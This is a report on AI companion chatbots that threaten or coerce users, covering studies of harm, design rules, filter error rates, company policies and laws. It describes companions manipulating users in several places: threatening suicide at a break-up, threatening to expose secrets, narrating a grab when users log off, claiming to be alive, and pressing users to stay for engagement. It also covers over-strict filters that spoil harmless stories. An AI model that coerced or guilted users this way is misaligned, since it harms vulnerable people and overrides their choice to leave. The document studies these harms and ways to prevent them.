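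Isolated users have more to lose when a companion threatens to leave. One person in the Replika posts was about to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, and Replika's unhelpful answers made things worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. However, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Both findings could be true. A companion may do more for someone with few friends, which would also make its threat to leave more frightening.

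Evidence about teenagers is limited, despite public concern. Teenagers have less experience of relationships to compare a companion with, and De Freitas suggests that their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis that found signs of over-attachment in Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. But forum posts can't show that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults, and participants in the trials and long-term surveys described below were adults or university students.

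The risk from past abuse is even harder to assess. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* links adolescents' emotional dependence on AI to emotional abuse by caregivers, which can include insults, threats and rejection. An unhappy home could lead adolescents to depend on a chatbot without making the chatbot's threats more frightening to them. Someone who grew up with threats might panic at one from an AI companion, or might recognise it sooner than other people and leave.

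A threat could also be more convincing to users who forget that the companion isn't real. Replika told some users that it was "real" and "alive", and several said they had forgotten it wasn't human. But users don't seem to need to believe the companion is real to feel guilty. One user wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them really loved each other.

### What weeks or months of use do

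A companion can itself increase attachment and belief in AI consciousness, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking version with those given a relationship-avoiding one.

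| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD |

The points are on 100-point scales, and SD means standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ. Neither health result differed detectably from zero. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious, and a single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief a month later.

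About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The most intensely relationship-seeking version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found little overall effect. It had 183 adults either chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. This is evidence against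 the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

Guingrich and Graziano also compared the 31 Replika users who scored worst on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with the other 47. The vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives. But with groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for three weeks of chatting.

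The longest studies are observational, so they can't separate the effects of companions from the reasons people use them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and that continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect link, well-being was about 0.03 standard deviations (SD) lower for each SD of earlier intensity, and about 0.02 SD lower for each SD of companionship use or of sharing personal information.

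Some of the association may run through time spent with other people. At the second survey, each extra SD of intensive chatbot use went with 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and each SD of such time went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so it is just as possible that people who were seeing less of their friends turned to Character.AI. The most intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this dropout statistically, but they still know least about these users.

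For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. It did not significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, although feeling less connected did predict more chatbot use later. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

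Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared Reddit users who had begun posting about Replika with similar users who hadn't. The Replika users came to use more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers identified these users from posts written from January 2023 onwards. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika during that period, so some of the distress may have come from losing a companion rather than from using Replika.

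All of these studies measure companion use in general, and none of them measures exposure to threats. Their small or absent average effects can't rule out serious harm to a minority, since

average effect = share of users threatened × effect on each of them

If 5% of users received a serious threat and each ended up with emotional health 0.4 SD worse, the average across all users would fall by 0.02 SD. Even Kirk and colleagues, who could estimate emotional health to within 0.05 SD either way, would probably miss a change that small. The small negative links in the Character.AI survey are no better evidence of harm from threats, because they could have arisen even if nobody had received one.

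### Relief, rehearsal and frightening stories

Companions also help people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found in experiments that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. De Freitas, a co-author, said the relief returned each day over a week of use but didn't build up. Some suicidal users in the Replika posts said chatting had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline".

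The relief may not last. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 new students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a student were less lonely at the end, although the chatbot improved mood more than journaling did. The researchers stress that they did not find that chatbots cause harm, and they think companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults.

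Their lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that the chatbot fell short because students had no chance to give anything back. Replika's users felt they were giving something back, and one said that they and their companion helped each other "get through the day". A companion's neediness may therefore be part of what makes it comforting, and that same neediness gives a self-harm threat its force. Laestadius and colleagues doubt that a company could easily remove the neediness without losing some of the comfort.

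Difficult role-play has uses that an always gentle companion couldn't serve. For example, someone who wants to practise refusing an aggressive ex needs a character who pushes back. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. Yuan and colleagues also heard about social rehearsal in interviews with 18 companion users. These are reports of benefit from practice in general, and these studies didn't compare a hostile practice partner with a friendly one.

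Many adults enjoy being frightened by a story. None of these studies shows harm to an adult who chooses a menacing character and enjoys it, though none of them looked for such harm. Shen and colleagues found "escapist roleplay" among the types of addiction in 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. They trace users' dependence to getting exactly what they want with minimal effort, which a character that frightened them against their will would not provide.

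### What people accept from human partners

A possessive companion might teach a user that jealousy and threats are a normal part of love, or it might do the reverse by letting her practise objecting to them. There seems to be no research testing either possibility. Knox and colleagues hypothesise that anxious, possessive companions could damage users' relationships with other people. Their examples include a Replika that said it preferred its user not to date anyone else, and an early chatbot on Microsoft's Bing that told a married journalist he wasn't happily married because he wasn't with the chatbot. Neither example shows what the user later tolerated from a human partner.

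The closest evidence concerns relationships in general. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that emotionally intelligent companions can improve users' mental health while harming their offline relationships. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater, mostly positive effect on their interactions with family and friends. These were self-reports about an ordinary Replika, so they provide little evidence about the effects of ongoing interaction with an abusive character.

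To find out whether possessive companions change what users accept from a partner, researchers would need to randomly assign willing adults to a possessive or a gentle character. Before and after, they would ask whether participants would accept behavior such as a partner checking their phone or forbidding them to see a friend. A survey of existing users wouldn't settle the question, because people who find controlling partners attractive may also choose controlling companions.

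### Harm from the threats themselves

The direct evidence is mostly users' own accounts. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was left afraid to try another AI relationship. One user in the Replika posts was distressed when their companion swung between affection and hostility. It said that it could steal their soul and physically harm them, that it no longer loved them, and that it was talking to other people. Laestadius and colleagues had a category for Replika making threats but did not publish a count. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* mentions a survey of 283 people with mental health problems, whose bad experiences with companions included attempts to manipulate or control them.

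These accounts show that threats from AI companions have frightened and upset some people, but not how many people or how long the distress usually lasts.

The claim that threats cause lasting harm, such as depression or withdrawal from other people, is still an inference. It assumes that users feel responsible for a companion, that this feeling makes them stay when threatened, and that staying makes their lives worse. The Replika posts support the first assumption for some users. The evidence for the second comes from the experiments on goodbyes, in which people stayed about a minute longer, some out of politeness, with a companion they had just met. The third hasn't been tested directly, and *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder.

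Researchers could test whether a companion's threats harm users without threatening anyone themselves. They could ask existing users to share their chats and rate their mood, sleep and time with friends every day for several months. When a companion made a threat, they could compare the following days with that user's ordinary days, and with the days after an equally heated scene that contained no threat.

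## Rules for telling role-play from intimidation

Companies have to decide what their AI companions may say long before anyone has measured how much harm threats do. A rule that is too strict ruins crime and horror stories for people who enjoy them, while one that is too loose may leave a user arguing with a character who pressures her to keep chatting when she wants to go to bed.

The four lines used earlier are a convenient test. A good rule would allow a crime boss to threaten to burn down a rival's house in a gang war the user asked for. It would stop a partner from threatening suicide when a user breaks up with him, and a companion from threatening to send a user's secrets to his sister. It would also stop a partner from grabbing a user who is logging off, unless the user had asked for that.

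### Four possible criteria

The table shows what would happen to each line if a company used only one criterion.

| Stop the line if… | Crime boss | Grab at log-off | Suicide at break-up | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it bears on a real choice | Allows | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| the user hasn't agreed to it, or can't freely end the scene | Allows | Stops, unless she asked for it | Stops | Stops |
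| the user is a minor | Allows for adults | Allows for adults | Allows for adults | Allows for adults |
| the user seems to believe it | Allows | Allows | Usually allows | Stops, if he believes it |

The real-choice criterion works well on these lines, but it goes wrong when leaving is part of the story. Someone might use a companion to practise walking out on an aggressive ex. She types "I'm leaving and you can't stop me", the character threatens her, and the exchange looks just like a real break-up with the companion. The criterion also misses abuse that doesn't press the user to do anything, such as telling her that she looks like an idiot, so a company would need a separate rule for insults.

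Agreement is hard to define. Under a loose definition, every user can end any scene by closing the app, so the criterion excludes nothing. Under a strict one, the user must have asked for this kind of content and must be able to end the scene without the character making her suffer for it. That rules out the suicide threat, but also good plot twists, such as an ally in a spy story suddenly pulling a gun on the user's character. The user would have enjoyed that twist less if she had approved it first. Agreement can also go out of date. A user who asked for a possessive boyfriend in March may be sick of him by September, while his description still calls him possessive.

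Age is the easiest criterion to write into a law, but it doesn't distinguish between the four lines. An age limit would keep a 16-year-old from a gangster story no worse than the novels in her school library, and it wouldn't protect the 21-year-old woman whose companion threatened suicide. Companies also have to find out how old users are, and the characters users choose are a poor guide. Kieserman and colleagues found that 20% of the Character.AI characters they studied were between 13 and 17, and suggest that teenagers may want to talk to characters their own age, but adults can write and use such characters too.

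It is hard to tell from a chat whether a user believes a threat, because a user who types "please, I'm scared" may be playing a frightened captive. A user may also believe only part of what a companion says. One woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker sent her companion a photo while travelling, and it recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant where it said it had eaten on a business trip. She knew the trip was made up, but she later found the restaurant. A threat can also mix truth and invention. If a companion threatens to tell a user's secrets to his sister, the secrets and the sister are real, even if the companion has no way to contact her.

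The criteria work better in combination. A company could stop any line that bears on a real choice, with an exception for adults who have asked for that kind of scene and have a reliable way out of it. The exception would lapse if the user seemed to believe the threat. This rule allows the crime boss, and also the grab for an adult who likes to end every evening that way. It stops the suicide threat when a user is really leaving, though the user could still write a break-up between two invented characters. The woman rehearsing how to leave her ex would have to tell the app beforehand that she was rehearsing.

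### How often a filter would be wrong

A company that adopts such a rule still needs software to apply it to millions of messages. Coercion is rare compared with harmless drama, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of replies that are really coercive, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged replies that are really coercive is

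bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a filter catches 95% of coercive replies and flags 2% of harmless ones. If one reply in 200 is coercive, only 19% of flagged replies are coercive, and about four out of five interruptions spoil a harmless scene. The company could instead run the same filter only on replies to goodbyes. The audit of companion apps found coercive restraint in about 5% of those replies on the five commercial apps, and at that rate 71% of flagged replies would be coercive. The narrower check would miss a threat in the middle of a quarrel, but it would interrupt far fewer stories.

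Keyword filters do worse, because "kill" appears in both the suicide threat and much gangster dialogue, while "I'll tell your sister everything" contains no word that a filter would catch.

Character.AI's users already complain that its filters ruin stories. They say that scenes break off halfway and that characters have become dull. In a post collected by Kieserman and colleagues, one user wrote that a favourite character who used to be "adventurous and magical" was now passive and forgetful. Users couldn't tell whether the filters or a change to the model had caused this. Others found the filtering inconsistent because it blocked sexual scenes but allowed remarks that degraded people for their gender or disability.

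If the app generates several candidates for each message, as Chai's did, a filter can discard the flagged ones and show another instead of cutting the reply off. With a false alarm, the user loses only one version of a line she never saw. If each of four candidates had an independent 5% chance of being a grab, all four would be grabs about once in 160,000 goodbyes. With a possessive character, the chance might be 50% for each candidate, and all four would be grabs at one goodbye in 16. The app would need a plain farewell in reserve for those cases.

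Chen and Hiniker describe a feature on the dating app Bumble that detects nudity in an image and blurs it, so that the recipient can decide whether to look. A companion app could cover a flagged line in the same way, which would suit an adult who likes to be surprised. But Bumble is shielding users from pictures that other people send, while a companion company would be hiding a line that its own software wrote and that it could replace instead.

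### Content tags

Fan-fiction archives deal with frightening material mostly by labelling it. On Archive of Our Own, writers tag their stories in great detail and readers choose what to open. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI could similarly put trigger warnings on characters and let users hide those meant for intimacy.

A tag might have helped the woman whose companion came from a book she had not read. She could at least have learned that he was based on a dangerous character before she became attached to him. But people overlook warnings, and the researchers note there is still little evidence on how well warnings reduce harm.

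Tags also suit finished stories better than chats. A fan-fiction writer knows how the story ends when she tags it, but a character's author can tag only the description because the model hasn't written the replies yet. A character tagged as gentle will keep that tag even if he turns threatening after 200 messages. Kieserman and colleagues therefore think platforms will probably also have to audit what characters say. A platform could send each popular character a few dozen farewells and tag it according to the replies.

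### Stop words and checks out of character

A stop word lets the user end a scene whatever the character says, as long as the app catches the word before the message reaches the model. Threatening lines left in the conversation history make further threats more likely, so the app would also have to remove the scene from what the model reads or replace it with a short neutral summary. Many users would want to keep a copy of the scene, which the app could save without feeding it back to the model.

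In an out-of-character check, the app asks whether the user wants to continue. Organisers of live role-playing games agree on the content of a scene before it starts, which is also the best time for an app to ask. A question in the middle of an interrogation scene spoils the mood, and a user who already feels guilty may say yes to avoid upsetting the character. The check should use buttons outside the chat, because the character can argue with an answer typed to him.

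### Accepting every goodbye

Chen and Hiniker first recommend that companions not resist when a user tries to end the relationship. They think companies can design companions to accept a break-up "with grace".

This requires more than ending threats. One of the study's participants decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. She described no threats in the farewell, but said it "made me second-guess everything", including whether to delete the app. A filter for coercion would have allowed both the farewell and the message she received when she logged in again years later to take part in the study, in which the companion said it had missed her.

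The researchers call the wider problem "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships so that people serve the product's interests rather than their own. Ending every message with a question would count if it kept people talking for the company's benefit, and so would a companion's threat of suicide. The definition shows what the two have in common, but it would be hard to enforce because someone has to decide whose interest a line serves. For example, "I've missed you" may please a lonely user and make the company money at the same time.

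A simpler rule would cover only what happens after a goodbye. The companion replies once, and its reply doesn't narrate force, mention its own suffering or ask a question. It then sends no notifications in character until the user comes back. The app should treat doubtful cases as real goodbyes, even though it will sometimes mistake a line in the story for one. If the stowaway says he has to go and the captain wishes the user a good night, the user loses one line and can carry on. The opposite mistake is worse, because the captain bars the door when the user really is trying to leave, perhaps because of an exam in the morning.

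### Whether strict limits send people elsewhere

Kieserman and colleagues worry that users may turn to less regulated platforms if a company restricts its characters too heavily. They name Janitor.AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI as other sites with user-made characters. Their evidence is that users were frustrated with Character.AI's filters, but they did not measure how many left.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants liked Kindroid because it would make explicit pictures that Replika and Nomi would not, and he was drawn to another app, Nastia, because its pictures could be even more explicit. He wanted sexual images, so his case is weak evidence about people who want menacing characters, but it makes the researchers' worry more plausible.

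Some restrictions are more likely than others to drive users to another service. A ban on threatening characters would give someone who role-plays with a crime boss a reason to leave, but a rule that companions must accept goodbyes would remove something few people seem to want. In the goodbye experiment, a third of the people who replied after the companion described grabbing them did so to object. Users who enjoy having a companion resist their goodbyes could turn that behavior on.

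### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

General assistants, which people also use as companions, have the most detailed public rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally relies more on good values and judgement than on strict rules, but it does tell Claude not to manipulate users against their interests, such as by threatening them. Companies that build products on Claude can't switch this protection off. The constitution also says that role-play a user has set up doesn't count as lying, because honesty concerns what Claude sincerely asserts.

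Together these provisions lead to sensible judgments about the four lines. The crime boss's line is acceptable because it belongs to a story the user set up and works against nobody's interests. The suicide threat and the blackmail are manipulation even when they come from a character. The grab is acceptable only if the user wanted it, which Claude would have to judge from the conversation.

The constitution is firmer about letting users believe they are talking to a human. Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing a persona, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. A user playing a captive can ask her captor whether he is human and get an answer in character, but if she asks because she has begun to wonder, Claude has to answer truthfully. The model has to judge whether she is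 sincere from her text alone.

The document describes intentions, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match them. It covers the company's main general-access models but does not fully fit some models built for specialised uses.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version groups them under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) prohibited "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asked for it. In one of its examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and refusing counts as a mistake.

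That rule is based on agreement. It suits the crime boss and would stop unprompted insults, but it does less to prevent pressure to stay, which need not be abusive. The 2025 rule on self-harm has a similar gap. It forbids the model to encourage self-harm and tells it how to respond when a user is at risk, but a character who threatens to kill himself isn't encouraging the user to self-harm. A stricter 2025 rule, on beliefs, told the model not to affirm or escalate ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress. A companion that claimed to be watching through the phone's camera would break it.

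Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, and users can still explicitly override the rules that OpenAI leaves to them. Two of the passages he quotes matter for AI companions.

One rule concerns what people would want on reflection. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may help her reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Similarly, if a user wanted to break up with a companion, it could ask once whether she was sure, but it could not try to keep her there because it had concluded that she really wanted to stay. The value of human agency supports the same limit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening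 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Under the other passage, a model that can take actions should treat their side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. This matters for the blackmail line because a companion with access to a user's email could send his secrets to his sister during a game. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and thinks it should cover all effects. He has a point in the blackmail case, because the message to the sister would be the main effect.

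He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases such as the grab at log-off.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. About a year earlier, it had released a flattering version of ChatGPT that did well on return visits. Following the stated intention would rule out training a model to keep people from leaving, but outsiders can't check what a company rewards in training.

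### What the companion companies do

Companion companies' known measures address sex and age more than coercion. Character.AI screens descriptions for forbidden words and has restricted replies over the years, presumably because so many of its users were minors. It used to accept users aged 13 and over in the United States. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25.

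If the age limit works, it protects teenagers from all four lines, but it changes nothing for adults. The buyer that won the platform in the bankruptcy auction will have to decide how to enforce the limit and whether to do anything about threats to adults.

Replika has relied on settings that users control, which follows the criterion of agreement, but many reviewers reported that the advances continued after they had used those settings. xAI, by contrast, instructed Ani to behave in some of the ways that a rule against intimidation would restrict.

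### Threats in American criminal law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect "true threats", which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned Billy Counterman, who had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, some of which told her to die. Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence.

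None of the four lines fits this test well. The crime boss's threat to a fictional house and the grab both take place within the story, and the Court distinguished true threats from jokes and from statements whose context shows that no violence will follow. The suicide threat is about violence to the speaker, and the blackmail involves no violence. Extortion laws cover threats to expose secrets, but they generally require an attempt to get money or something else of value, and it isn't clear that keeping an app installed would qualify.

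The test also requires a speaker with a state of mind, which a language model may not have. A company that knew its companion was frightening people and ignored it might be reckless in the ordinary sense. But Counterman wrote his own messages, so his case doesn't settle how the test would apply to a company whose software writes the messages.

### Laws written for companions

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The protocol responds to what the user writes, so it doesn't apply to any of the four lines.

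California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their companions from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" for users. The words seem broad enough to cover a character who says he will kill himself if the user leaves, though the legislature was mainly concerned with users at risk. If courts read them that way, a company could not defend such a threat on the grounds that the character is fictional. People who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

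SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they should take a break and that the companion is not human. These reminders would help someone who had started to believe the fiction, but they would have done little for the woman whose companion threatened suicide, because she was frightened even though she knew he wasn't a real person.

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game. Kieserman and colleagues warn that proposals which treat chatbots mainly as romantic partners may overlook people who want a single dramatic scene. A chatbot that plays a mafia boss for one evening could still fall under the law, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not on how one person uses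 it.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, a 2026 measure, more directly addresses how companions respond when users try to leave. It covers techniques that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a companion or prolong one. Its examples include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation or delete an account. The suicide threat closely fits that description, as do many milder replies. The measure is therefore broader than a ban on threats, though it does not cover adult users.

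Older consumer law can also apply to emotional lures. Chen and Hiniker describe the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Match Group, whose dating service had used notices about romantic interest to get people to subscribe. A permanent order restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The Commission didn't have to prove a threat. A company might face a similar case if its AI companion tells a user something false to stop him from cancelling.

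### China and the European Union

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from harming users' dignity and mental health through verbal violence or emotional manipulation, and from using "emotional traps" to push them into unreasonable decisions. It also required companion services to offer a convenient way to leave, and to stop promptly when a user asked to by pressing a button or typing a keyword. This rule was close to a legal requirement for a stop word, and it applied to adults as well as minors. The draft's ban on content that promotes violence could also have applied to some crime stories.

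Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended it. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

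The main obstacle to a case is showing significant harm. In the experiment on goodbyes, the companion's role-played grab kept people talking for less than a minute longer. Someone who pays a companion to keep their secrets, or gives up a friendship because the companion threatens suicide, would have a much better case.

The table gives the likeliest reading of each law for a line that a companion writes in character.

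| Law | Crime boss | Grab at log-off | Suicide at break-up | Exposure of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US true-threat test | No | No | No | No |
| New York's companion law | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | Probably | No |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | No | Possibly, for minors | Yes, for minors | Possibly, for minors |
| China's 2025 draft | Possibly | Yes, if it delays leaving | Yes | Yes |
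| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Unlikely | With significant harm | With significant harm |

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

American laws that restrict what a companion may write could face a First Amendment challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority treated games as speech, like books and films, and pointed out that Grimms' fairy tales are violent too. If courts treat a chatbot's output as speech, a law that kept teenagers from using a companion playing a crime boss would face the same objection.

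In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, the company behind Character.AI asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots had written. In May 2025, the judge said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the argument remained open. The parties settled before trial, and a district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

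The judge also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas or expression in the chats. A suit over an app that let a companion continue after the user typed "stop" would fit the design category fairly well, but a suit over how cruelly a mafia boss spoke in a scene the user wanted would concern expression. The suicide threat is harder to classify because the character's words frightened the user, but she could argue that the defect was the makers' failure to ensure that the companion would let her leave.
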